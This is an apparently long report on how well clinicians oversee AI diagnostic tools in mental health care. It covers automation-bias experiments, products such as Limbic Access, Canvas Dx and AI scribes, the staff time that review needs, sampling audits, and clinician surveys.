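- CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians' final answer was right in 31 of these, so *d* is about 34%.
- CORA was right in the other 644, and the physicians' final answer was wrong in 67 of these, so *o* is about 10%.
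- The final error is therefore (61 + 67) / 736, or 17.4%, compared with 12.5% for CORA alone.

Jacobs's and Leroy's results allow similar estimates. The figures for Jacobs are approximate because they use the experts' scores as if they were shares of correct answers. The last column shows how inaccurate a tool would have to be for these reviewers to improve on it, if they kept correcting its errors and overturning its correct outputs at the same rates.

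| Experiment | AI outputs wrong | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Final error | Review helps if the tool is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, antidepressants | 33% | 30% | 62% | 64% | 67% |
| Leroy and colleagues, autism referral | 24% | 40% | 38% | 43% | 48% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 17% | 24% |

In all three experiments, people using AI made more errors than the AI would have made alone. Jacobs and Leroy chose how often their tools would be wrong, so the comparison is less meaningful for their experiments.

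The dermatology figures suggest what might happen with psychiatric diagnoses. When Sarma tested newer models on cases from the DSM teaching book, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 124 right diagnoses and 133 wrong ones. Reviewers who performed like Chanda's physicians would remove about 45 of the wrong diagnoses and 13 of the right ones. The more accurate o3-pro listed 135 right and 48 wrong, and the same reviewers would remove about 16 of the wrong diagnoses and 14 of the right ones. Psychiatrists may do better or worse than Chanda's physicians.

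### Clinicians with AI, compared with either alone

Other trials have let physicians consult a language model freely. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional-resources group, so the physicians who could consult it gained little of that advantage.

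A more structured process may help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested AI as either a first or a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians diagnosed better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but they did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found the same pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, who did tasks such as classifying images and detecting fake reviews.

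The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results 0.54 worse than the AI's alone, as Meehl would have expected. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

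This is a reason to expect review to work better when clinicians are skilled at the diagnosis in question. A psychiatrist who has assessed hundreds of people for bipolar disorder may be more likely to know when to doubt a tool's suggestion than a family doctor who rarely makes that diagnosis.

### Judging before seeing the output

Reviewers who record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two. In a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) found that judging for themselves first made participants less likely to follow misleading advice. This result may not apply to clinicians, and in 2023 Maslej and colleagues wrote that nobody had explored how such methods would affect decisions in psychiatric care.

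The method has limits even when clinicians follow it. All the physicians in Chanda's study answered first, but they still abandoned their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong. In another 44 cases, the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, and no physician reached the right one.

Recording an answer first may also make people reluctant to give it up. Physicians gave a wrong final answer 67 times when CORA was right, and in 61 of those cases their first answer had also been wrong. Chanda and colleagues had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so they could not test whether answering first caused this.

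In mental health, an independent judgement would usually require the clinician to interview the patient. A clinician who reads only the AI's transcript can form an opinion before seeing the suggested diagnosis, but that opinion still depends on the questions the AI chose.

### Transcripts, sources and explanations

None of the experiments above compared reviewers who had an interview transcript with reviewers who had only a summary, so the transcript's effect on their accuracy is unknown. Leroy's participants could read all the notes, with the relevant sentences underlined, and some still followed wrong suggestions.

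Chanda's results suggest that supporting material can even mislead reviewers. When physicians had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one, they abandoned their answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a cited passage supported CORA, and in 2 of 25 if they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and the study didn't control which passages seemed convincing. Still, a psychiatric tool that prints a patient's words beside each DSM criterion could have the same problem. "I haven't slept properly for a week" looks like good evidence of mania if the reader doesn't know that the patient was exhausted and wanted to sleep.

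Explanations of how a model reached its answer have not reliably helped either. In Jacobs's experiment, clinicians scored lowest, averaging 0.262, when a bad recommendation came with a list of the patient features behind it. In Jabbour's trial, accuracy with the biased predictions was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations across their experiments.

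A developer could instead let the tool withhold an answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes a test with clinicians in which this approach reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but the clinicians missed more cases. A service that screens for suicide risk might reasonably reject that trade-off.

### Time pressure, training and feedback

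Time pressure may lead reviewers to miss more AI errors and to overturn more correct outputs. In an editorial on Jabbour's trial, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, Rohan Khera and colleagues expected time pressure to make automation bias worse, presumably because accepting an answer is quicker than checking it. But Cenacchi and colleagues cite research in which physicians with a heavy mental workload were more likely to reject an algorithm's advice. The trial in Pakistan allowed 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, while a clinician who signs reports between appointments may have much less.

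The radiologists' results show that clinical experience helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. General knowledge of AI seems to help less. In Jacobs's experiment, clinicians who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew nothing about it. But clinicians with greater familiarity were also less accurate, probably because they were more sceptical and rejected good advice too.

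Feedback looks more promising. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro's team had collected. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback, in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. People who worked with the AI and received explanations but no feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did about 0.3 better, though this estimate is uncertain. No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain this result.

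Clinicians may also be slow to learn from feedback. In the 2026 experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggled to learn from patient outcomes that contradicted an AI's suggestions.

Psychiatric reviewers rarely get clear feedback on whether a diagnosis was right. A service could provide it by giving reviewers practice cases with AI outputs, some of them wrong, and then showing them the diagnosis from a careful structured interview. This would teach them what that tool gets wrong, which a general course on AI can't do.

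### Loss of skill

All these experiments tested people over a short period. Review may become less effective over the years if clinicians rely on AI and get less practice themselves.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on a screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that experienced Polish doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload might explain part of the drop.

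Psychiatric interviewing is a very different skill from spotting a growth on a screen, but it also takes practice, especially in asking about things a patient hasn't mentioned. If trainees mostly review interviews conducted by AI, they may learn to judge whether a transcript supports a diagnosis without learning which questions to ask.

Even a moderate loss of skill could lead reviewers to add more errors than they remove. Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers overturn 3% of its correct outputs. If they correct 40% of its mistakes, they remove 4 errors per 100 patients and add 2.7. If they later correct only 25%, they remove 2.5 and still add 2.7. A service that tested its reviewers only in the first year would miss this decline.

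### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that results like these undermine laws that rely on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can justify using a faulty algorithm because a person makes the final decision, and if the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

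Green was writing about government, but a clinic could reason the same way. Suppose a clinic learns that an intake chatbot suggests a disorder for a third of people who don't have one, but buys the chatbot anyway because a psychologist will sign every report. If the psychologist corrects 34% of these mistakes, as Chanda's physicians did, about 22 of every 100 people without a disorder will keep a wrong diagnosis. Without the expectation of review, the clinic might have rejected the chatbot.

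Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that their form of human oversight works. They could adopt the algorithm only after the public had a chance to review that evidence. The proposal does not call for removing people from decisions.

Supporters of review can reply that the experiments leave out its main advantage, which is that a clinician can learn more by examining the patient and talking to relatives. Clinicians may also rely less on AI when the patient is in front of them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where physicians' notes showed no detectable sign that they had copied the chatbot's assessments. This is some evidence against automation bias, though the physicians may also have ignored the chatbot when it was right.

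This is a good reply on behalf of clinicians who do their own assessment, but it doesn't support a rule that lets someone approve a report without meeting the patient, because that reviewer is in much the same position as the participants in these experiments. Green's demand for evidence is reasonable in both cases. Before relying on review, a clinic could give its reviewers a mix of right and wrong outputs and measure how many of each they change.

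## How supervision is organised in services that use these tools

Clinicians in the experiments judged written cases and had few other tasks, but in working services they review AI output alongside their other work. The service decides whether they see it before, during or after their own contact with the patient, and this timing affects what they can check.

### Intake before an assessment

NHS Talking Therapies provides psychological treatment for anxiety and depression in England. About 40% of its local services use Limbic Access, a chatbot through which people can refer themselves, according to NICE's *Information about the technologies*. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the health service on treatments and technologies.

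Patients answer the chatbot's questions about their symptoms and complete the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7. A machine-learning model then estimates which problems are most likely. If it can't distinguish between them, it adds questionnaires for specific disorders, such as panic disorder. The software then puts a report in the patient's record, where a clinician can read it before the assessment.

*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* (Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the layout of a Limbic referral report. The report starts with a Limbic referral label and the patient's level of risk, followed by the AI's suggested main and secondary problems, and then the problem the patient considers most important. Anyone who reads from the top therefore sees the AI's opinion before the patient's. People who judge a case for themselves first may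 be harder to mislead, so a report that puts the patient's opinion before the AI's would be worth testing.

The clinicians who read these reports are often early in their careers. Mircea and colleagues, some of whom work for Limbic, surveyed 131 of the service's psychological wellbeing practitioners, who carry out initial assessments. About 91% had been in the job for less than five years.

These practitioners make the final decision. Under the service's manual, staff should not assign a "problem descriptor", its diagnostic label, until a clinician has completed a full assessment. If the clinician disagrees with the AI, the service uses the clinician's label. But the company's studies of assessment times and clinicians' experience don't report how often clinicians disagreed with the AI, so they can't show how many AI errors clinicians corrected.

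When someone reports suicidal intent before their appointment, the chatbot immediately directs them to emergency services and sends a "crisis alert" to the service using it.

NICE evaluated the chatbot only as a way to gather information and did not assess its suggested diagnoses. Experts quoted in NICE's *Committee discussion* worried that the software might present information selectively and steer clinicians towards a wrong diagnosis. They also thought it could help, because inexperienced staff often collect too little information before an assessment. According to NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2025), services can use Limbic Access and a competitor, Wysa, for people aged 16 and over, but only once the tools have regulatory approval and while the required evidence is being collected.

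Some developers build tools that don't suggest a diagnosis. *Feasibility and Acceptability of an AI-Driven Conversational Platform for Structured Autism History* describes one that helps adults record their experiences before an autism assessment. Such a tool can't mislead a reviewer with a suggested diagnosis, but its choice of questions can still influence the reviewer.

### Limbic's results in nine NHS services

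*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) examines Limbic's effects using data from 64,862 patients, a third of whom had used the chatbot. It compares these users with patients who arrived by other routes, such as a phone call or a family doctor's referral. Some of the researchers had developed the chatbot and brought it to market.

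| Outcome | Chatbot | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of assessment | 41.6 minutes | 54.4 minutes |
| Average wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days |
| Dropped out | 21.9% | 26.7% |
| Moved to a different level of treatment | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Recovered by the end of treatment | 58% | 27.4% |

Patients weren't randomly assigned to a route, and those who used the chatbot had somewhat milder problems. Rollwage and colleagues adjusted for severity, but they had no demographic information about the other patients and could not measure motivation.

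The difference in recovery is probably much too large to be the chatbot's effect. Ni and Jia list another study of Limbic, in which recovery rates rose from 47.1% before services adopted it to 48.9% afterwards. If the chatbot raised a patient's chance of recovery by 30 percentage points and a third of patients used it, a service's overall rate should rise by about 10 points. A rise of 1.8 points would fit that effect only if about 6% of patients used it. The two studies may have measured recovery differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a big gap.

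Shorter assessments are more plausible, though scheduling may explain part of the difference, because the services used the chatbot's information to book shorter appointments for milder cases and longer ones for complex cases. NICE considered the net time saved uncertain, and its experts expected clinicians to use any spare time for better conversations with patients rather than shorten appointments.

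Fewer changes of treatment could mean that assessors chose the right treatment more often, that the patients had simpler problems, or that staff were less willing to revisit a decision. If better information were the reason, chatbot users who answered the clinical questions should have had fewer changes than those who skipped them. The researchers found no significant difference, but only 153 of the people who skipped the questions had finished treatment, too few for a reliable comparison.

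Some evidence suggests that the chatbot improves access. NICE cites a peer-reviewed study in which it increased referrals from ethnic minorities and people with diverse gender identities. Better access would be a benefit even if the AI's suggested diagnoses were no better than a questionnaire's.

### An aid that can decline to answer

Canvas Dx, made by the American company Cognoa, helps clinicians diagnose autism in children aged 18 months to 6 years who may have a developmental delay. The FDA (2025) describes it as "an aid in the diagnosis" of autism that is "not intended for use as a stand-alone diagnostic device".

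The software combines questionnaires from a parent and a clinician with a trained analyst's answers about two home videos of the child, so unlike most chatbot interviews, it doesn't depend on one person's account. The result is "positive", "negative" or "indeterminate".

In the company's main trial, specialists diagnosed 425 children without knowing the software's results. The FDA's percentages and the error counts reported in Contemporary Pediatrics' *Cognoa ASD diagnosis aid authorized for marketing* together imply these results:

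| | Positive | Negative | Indeterminate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children with autism | 63 | 1 | 58 | 122 |
| Children without autism | 15 | 56 | 232 | 303 |

The software's positive results were correct for 63 of 78 children (81%), and its negative results were correct for 56 of 57 (98%). But it gave a definite answer for only 32% of the children.

The official sensitivity of 98% leaves out indeterminate results. The software correctly identified 63 of the 64 autistic children for whom it gave an answer, but that is only 52% of all 122 autistic children. The false positive rate is 5% if we count all 303 children without autism, but the software gave no answer for 232 of them. It wrongly identified 15 of the other 71 as autistic, or 21%.

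It is still better for a tool to give no result than an unreliable one, provided someone assesses the children who get no result. Clinicians can then spend more time on difficult cases, but they also need to check the definite results, since about one in five positive results in the trial was wrong.

Later figures look better. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of FDA-authorised products, reports a positive predictive value of 92.4% in ordinary use, where the software gave a definite answer for 63% of 254 children. Much of the improvement in predictive value probably comes from who took the test, since about 69% of the children who got a definite answer in ordinary use had autism, compared with 47% in the trial. With the trial's sensitivity and specificity, that difference alone would raise the positive predictive value to about 91%. The specialists who made the reference diagnoses in ordinary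 use also worked from the same questionnaires and videos as the software, so they could have missed the same things.

### Who makes the autism diagnosis

*Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device into the ECHO Autism* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025) followed 80 children whose primary care doctors used Canvas Dx. Cognoa sponsored the study and employed some of the researchers, though an independent party did the first analysis.

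At the first visit, which took 45 minutes on average, the doctor observed the child and went through the DSM-5 criteria with the parent. The doctor and parent then completed their questionnaires, and analysts scored the videos. At the second visit, the doctor combined the tool's result with their own findings and made the diagnosis. When the result was indeterminate, the doctor relied on their own assessment.

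The software gave 40 positive and 2 negative results, and the doctors agreed with all 42. Their agreement is less convincing because they had supplied some of the software's information and saw its result before deciding. The other 38 results were indeterminate, and 30 of those children did not have autism. The software therefore ruled out autism in only 2 of the 32 children without it, and the doctors had to rule it out in the other 30.

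With Canvas Dx, families got an autism diagnosis in 39 days on average, while waits at nearby specialist centres were 180 to 264 days. But the seven doctors had already trained to diagnose autism without the software, and the study had no comparison group of similar doctors working without it. Most of the time saved may have come from avoiding the specialists' waiting list. The doctors' questionnaire took just over 6 minutes, compared with about 20 minutes for the observation test they normally used.

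*Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool Into an Outpatient Developmental* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) reports on a smaller study of 28 children at a hospital in Washington, DC. None of the three researchers lists an affiliation with Cognoa. Specialists examined each child for about an hour and reviewed the available records. They rejected two of the 22 definite answers Canvas Dx gave: one positive result for a child without autism and one negative result for a child with it. The specialists weren't blinded to the software's results, so they might have disagreed more often if they had decided independently.

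One clinician said the software confirmed their impression without necessarily changing the diagnosis, and suggested that less specialised colleagues might benefit more. Those colleagues may also be less able to recognise a wrong result.

### Draft notes that a clinician signs

With an AI scribe, the clinician interviews the patient, the software drafts the record, and the clinician corrects and signs it. Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues tested such software at the Charité hospital in Berlin (*AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews*, 2026). The researchers' listed affiliations include the company developing the software.

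Volunteers played patients in six interviews. The software transcribed each recording, used GPT-4 to summarise it in segments of about five minutes, and filled in a standard psychiatric report. The interviewers also wrote their own reports. The researchers checked both sets of reports against the recordings for items such as symptoms, medication and family history.

The AI's reports were accurate on 78% of items and the interviewers' on 94%. On average, an AI report left out 33.5 items and included 13.2 that the recording didn't support, compared with 6.3 and 7 for an interviewer's report.

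Some of the mistakes could have affected care. One interviewer recorded that a patient had passive wishes to die but no suicidal thoughts or plans. The AI's report on the same patient read "Suicidality is present" and listed hallucinations the patient didn't have. In another case, the AI caught an interviewer's mistake. The interviewer had recorded a perfect score on a memory test, although the patient had forgotten some of the words.

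More than 70% of the AI's errors were omissions. Reviewers probably find these harder to catch than false statements, because nothing in a fluent report shows that a detail is missing. Clinicians who sign their notes at the end of the day may no longer remember the detail themselves.

Checking the report against the transcript doesn't always help either, because the transcript can be wrong. One patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards in a test of concentration, but the software missed two letters. Anyone reading only the transcript would have thought the patient had failed. Only the recording or the interviewer's memory could correct the error.

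Six simulated interviews are too few to estimate error rates in a real clinic, and newer models may do better than GPT-4. The study also compared unedited drafts with human reports, so it doesn't show how many errors remain after a clinician corrects the draft.

A Korean study found warning signs in many more summaries, according to Omnicuris, a medical education site. For *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling*, Yang and colleagues (2026) used automatic rules to check 139 AI summaries of counselling cases. The rules flagged possible unsupported content in 41% of them, overdiagnosis in 31.7% and unnecessary medical language in 54.7%.

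A rule can flag a harmless phrase or miss a serious mistake, so the flag rates aren't error rates. Yang and colleagues propose holding back problematic summaries until a clinician has checked them against the session notes. But 91.4% of the summaries had at least one flag, so holding back every flagged summary would send about 127 of the 139 to a clinician and save little time compared with checking them all.

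### Reviewing an AI consultation remotely

Google has tested a different arrangement in general medicine, with actors playing the patients. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a version of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE that interviews patients without giving them individual medical advice. The software drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary care doctor later reviews the drafts in an interface called the "clinician cockpit" and authorises the clinical decision.

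Reviewing consultations gives the doctor control over what the patient is told, and the two don't have to be available at the same time. The doctor could be hundreds of miles away, which would help in areas with few clinicians.

For a psychiatric diagnosis, the main weakness is that the reviewer still depends on the AI's questions. The reviewer therefore needs to be able to send further questions or arrange an appointment, as well as approve or edit the draft. A doctor who reads about suicidal intent the next morning may also be too late, so a mental health version would need an immediate alert like Limbic's.

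### How much staff time review takes

The basic calculation is simple:

hours per week = referrals per week × minutes per review / 60

Suppose a service gets 200 AI referrals a week and a full-time clinician has 25 hours a week for this work. The first two review times in the table are assumptions, and the third is the average length of an assessment in the Limbic study.

| What the clinician does | Minutes per referral | Hours per week | Full-time clinicians |
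|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the AI's report | 2 | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| Checks the report against the patient's answers | 10 | 33.3 | 1.3 |
| Assesses the patient, with the report to hand | 41.6 | 138.7 | 5.5 |

All three could count as "review", but the last takes about 20 times as long as the first. A company that promises large savings may be assuming the first, while a patient who hears that a professional reviewed their diagnosis may imagine the last.

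In NHS Talking Therapies a clinician assesses the patient anyway, so the only extra work is reading the report. The clinicians Mircea and colleagues surveyed did about 8.5 assessments a week. At 10 minutes per report, the reading would take 85 minutes a week. If each report also shortened the assessment by 12.7 minutes, as Rollwage and colleagues found, the clinician would save 108 minutes on assessments, a net saving of 23 minutes a week. If reports shortened assessments by only half as much, the clinician would work about half an hour more each week.

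NICE calculated that a very small time saving would cover Limbic's licence fee of £4.20 to £6.59 per referral, but the time clinicians spend reading the reports has to be subtracted from any saving.

Review is harder to sustain in a service that adds it as a separate job, because rising referrals can leave less time for each case. One reviewer with 25 hours can spend 7.5 minutes on each of 200 referrals. If the chatbot attracts more people and referrals rise to 300, the reviewer has only 5 minutes for each. Managers could keep reporting that a clinician reviews every case, even though the reviews have become a third shorter.

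### Checking every case or only a sample

A service could save time by checking every case at first and only a sample once the tool has proved reliable. The difficulty is deciding when it has. Suppose reviewers check 250 reports and find no serious errors. As a rule of thumb, the highest error rate consistent with that result is three divided by the number checked:

3 / 250 = 1.2%

Two hundred reports a week could still include two or three serious errors. The 250 reports might also cover only a few people with bipolar disorder or psychosis, for whom errors could be much more common.

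Sampling is also slow to detect new problems. Suppose a service produces 200 reports a week and reviewers check a random 20. A software update then causes serious errors in 2% of reports, or four a week. Even if reviewers recognise every error they see, they will find none in about two weeks out of three. They have about a 20% chance of finding none for four weeks, by which time about 16 patients will have been affected.

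Checking a sample of reports helps a service monitor the tool but doesn't protect the patients whose reports nobody checks. That may be acceptable for booking appointments, but for diagnoses it would be safer to check every case and use sampling to audit the reviewers. If a service does sample, it should still check every report that mentions suicide, psychosis or possible mania, along with a random selection of the rest. Checking only the reports that the software marks as uncertain would miss mistakes it made with high confidence.

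### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs access to the original material. For an AI scribe, this means the recording as well as the transcript, and for an AI interview, the patient's own answers. Canvas Dx lets the clinician watch the home videos, which is more useful than seeing only a "positive" result. If the material lacks the fact that would settle the diagnosis, the reviewer has to be able to contact the patient.

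Clinicians also need the authority to reject the tool's output before anyone acts on it. In the services that Rollwage and colleagues studied, the chatbot's questionnaire scores helped determine how long an assessment would be. Someone who played down their symptoms might get a short appointment, leaving the clinician less time to notice. Clinicians should be able to extend the appointment or book another, and to record that the diagnosis is still uncertain.

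The service has to set aside enough time for reviews, and it should measure how long they actually take. Otherwise it won't notice when a rise in referrals cuts them from 10 minutes to 2.

A record of changes should include the AI's original output, the clinician's diagnosis and the reason for any difference. If the software keeps only the version the clinician signed, nobody can later tell whether the clinician changed the AI's output. A high approval rate doesn't show that a tool is accurate, so the service could also have a second clinician assess some patients without seeing the output.

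Services also need to know when the software changes. The FDA has approved a plan that lets Cognoa retrain Canvas Dx, adjust its thresholds and add questions of the same kind without applying for a new clearance each time, provided it tests each change first. Cognoa can therefore fix problems quickly, but a clinician's experience with last year's version may be a poor guide to this year's. After an update, a service could retest the software on saved cases. If the questions patients answer have also changed, clinicians should go back to checking every new case closely for a while.

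## What surveys, complaints and documented failures show

Many clinicians use AI outside any organised service, often through a general-purpose chatbot. Most evidence about how they use it comes from surveys, and most evidence about their mistakes comes from complaints, official investigations and court orders.

### How many clinicians use AI, and for what

The American Psychological Association's latest Practitioner Pulse Survey covered 1,742 licensed psychologists with doctorates who were treating patients. According to *38% of psychologists fear job loss from AI* in Becker's Behavioral Health, 44% of them had never used AI at work in 2025, down from 71% in 2024. Monthly use rose from 11% to 29%.

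In October 2025, the National Register of Health Service Psychologists, a credentialing body, asked 528 people, mostly licensed psychologists, about using AI for specific tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice* (2025) reports that 40% of the 294 who used AI had it answer work-related questions, 32% had it write session or progress notes, and 21% had it generate recommendations. Diagnosis isn't among the seven main uses listed. Only 29% of respondents considered it ethical to have AI interpret data, but 49% considered it ethical to use it for treatment planning. This is odd, since a treatment plan depends on someone having interpreted the data correctly.

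*Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026) found that looking things up and checking facts were also the most common professional uses in Sweden. These uses could include a kind of AI output that review rules rarely cover. When a psychologist describes a patient's symptoms to a chatbot and asks what might explain them, the answer is a suggested diagnosis, but there is no report to approve and probably no trace of it in the patient's record.

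Psychiatrists use AI mainly for paperwork. The American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026) reports that 20% use it for clinical notes and 12% for administrative tasks. These are corrected figures from June 2026. The association's original April release, *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), gave 26% and 16%, so press coverage from the spring overstates both.

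The four surveys asked different questions but found a similar share of non-users:

| Survey | Respondents | Not using AI at work |
|---|---|---|
| Becker’s Behavioral Health, on US psychologists | 1,742 | 44% had never used it |
| National Register of Health Service Psychologists | 528 | 43% had not used it in the past six months |
| American Psychiatric Association | More than 2,000 | 40% had not used it in their practice |
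| Vernmark and Andersson, including students | 1,077 | More than a third had never used it |

### What the 80% figure means

The best-known result of the psychiatrists' survey is that 80% of respondents were "very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals don't have adequate training in AI". The association surveyed practising members in the United States and Canada in January and early February 2026. It gives no response rate, but the roughly 2,000 who answered were about 5% of its more than 40,400 members.

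The statement is about the profession in general. Respondents were more positive about themselves, with 65% feeling somewhat informed about AI and 18% very informed, so many must have been worried about their colleagues.

The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products* cites the 80% figure in support of SB 903, the vetoed bill that would have required licensed professionals to approve AI diagnoses. But these professionals would have been the reviewers. If they lack training in AI, that is a reason to train them before relying on their approval, and a weak argument for requiring it. General training may not be enough, since physicians in Pakistan did worse when given flawed ChatGPT advice, even after 20 hours of instruction.

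### Almost everyone says they review

In the National Register's survey, 96.6% of AI users said they review or edit AI-generated content before official use. If by this they meant carefully checking it against their own assessment, nearly all of them would already be doing the main thing the review laws require.

The survey responses about reviewing or editing AI-generated content probably mean much less than they suggest. "Review or edit" covers anything from correcting a typing error to reassessing the patient, and the content includes emails and presentations as well as clinical notes. People also tend to overstate how carefully they work, especially when their credentialing body asks. The survey did not test whether respondents found the errors in the content.

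The answers about privacy are more revealing because they reflect less well on the respondents. Thirty-nine users (13.3%) had entered protected health information, such as names, diagnoses or notes, into an AI tool. This can be lawful, and 27 of the 39 said their tool complied with federal health privacy law. But four admitted that their tool did not comply and that they had no privacy agreement with the vendor. Only 41% of users always obtained consent before using AI with patient data, though the question may not have applied to the many users who never entered any.

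### People who ask a chatbot first

In April 2026 the American Psychological Association emailed a survey about patients' use of chatbots to a random sample of more than 22,000 licensed psychologists. It got 1,242 responses, which it reports as a completion rate of 6.3%. According to the association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, 39% of respondents had talked with patients who had used AI to diagnose themselves, and 35% had patients who used it as an additional mental health professional.

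Such a low completion rate could produce a large bias, even with random invitations. If psychologists with self-diagnosing patients were twice as likely to respond as other psychologists, the true figure would be about 24%.

The 39% is also a share of psychologists, and the share of patients could be far smaller. Suppose each psychologist had 30 patients, all equally likely to have diagnosed themselves with AI and to mention it. About 1.6% of patients would then be enough to produce the result:

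1 − (1 − 0.0163)³⁰ ≈ 0.39

Other striking figures have the same problem. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 77% of psychologists have patients who use AI, but this includes patients who chat with it for fun. Of the Swedish respondents, 45% had patients or clients who used AI specifically for mental health. In JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, which surveyed digital psychiatry specialists, the figure was 33%.

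None of these surveys includes people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms and never see a clinician. The American Psychological Association acknowledges this and suspects there are many more of them. A duty on clinicians can't protect these people, because no licensed professional sees the chatbot's output.

Rules can restrict what companies claim, at least in principle. But seven months after California's ban on such claims took effect, CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) reported that anyone could easily start talking to a chatbot character named "Psychologist", which called itself an expert in "empathy" and "active listening".

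The psychologists' association advises people to verify any mental health information from AI with a health care practitioner. This is also professional review, but the patient has to arrange it. Clinicians could make it easier by asking new patients whether a chatbot has suggested a diagnosis, and by reading the conversation if the patient is willing to share it. Someone who has spent weeks discussing bipolar disorder with a chatbot may describe their symptoms in terms learned from those conversations, and a clinician would want to know that before counting the symptoms toward a diagnosis.

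### The case for access

The strongest practical objection to mandatory review is that places with too few mental health providers also have too few reviewers. If the alternative is no assessment, an imperfect AI interview might still help. In the April survey, 40% of the psychologists surveyed were optimistic that chatbots will be able to help patients when no professional is available, but 94% said today's chatbots can't treat conditions with enough nuance.

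An AI interview should be compared with a questionnaire, not just with no screening. People without a clinician can already fill in a PHQ-9, which takes a few minutes and has well-known error rates. The developer of an AI interview would have to show that people in shortage areas do better with it than with the questionnaire. Neither tool adds therapists, so a person who screens positive may just join a longer queue.

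Professional review is also more compatible with access to care than the objection assumes. In the ECHO Autism study, a doctor examined every child, yet families waited months less than at nearby specialist centres because trained primary care doctors made the diagnoses. SB 903 would have made this approach harder in mental health care by barring most family doctors from approving AI results. A law that let more kinds of clinicians review these results, with training for each disorder, would address much of the objection without letting software diagnose people unsupervised.

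Access is also a weak reason to skip review of a diagnosis that leads to medication, because the person needs a prescriber anyway.

### Complaints to the California board

The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences reported in 2026 that it had received "a few complaints" about AI in therapy within the past year. It described three:

- A therapist used AI to write therapy notes although the person complaining had declined to consent.
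- A therapist accidentally pasted a client's identifying information into an AI tool.
- A therapist used AI to guide their interactions with a client during a session.

The board lists these as complaints received and doesn't say whether it upheld them. Reviewing the AI's output would have helped little in any of the three cases. In the first, the therapist needed to check for consent before turning the software on, however accurate the notes were. In the second, the harm was done once the information left the therapist's computer. In the third, the therapist would have had to judge each suggestion within seconds while listening to the client.

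None of the three alleges a wrong diagnosis. That is weak evidence that wrong diagnoses are rare, because patients can complain only about what they notice. A patient may well find out that a therapist ignored their refusal, but a patient wrongly diagnosed with generalised anxiety has no obvious way to discover the mistake, or to learn that software suggested the diagnosis.

In its workload estimate, the board expected SB 903 to increase complaints about its licensees by 5%, or 150 a year, which implies that it already receives about 3,000 a year. A handful of complaints about AI would be around one in a thousand. But the National Register's survey found that 39 of 528 psychologists had put protected information into AI tools, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how often therapists do such things.

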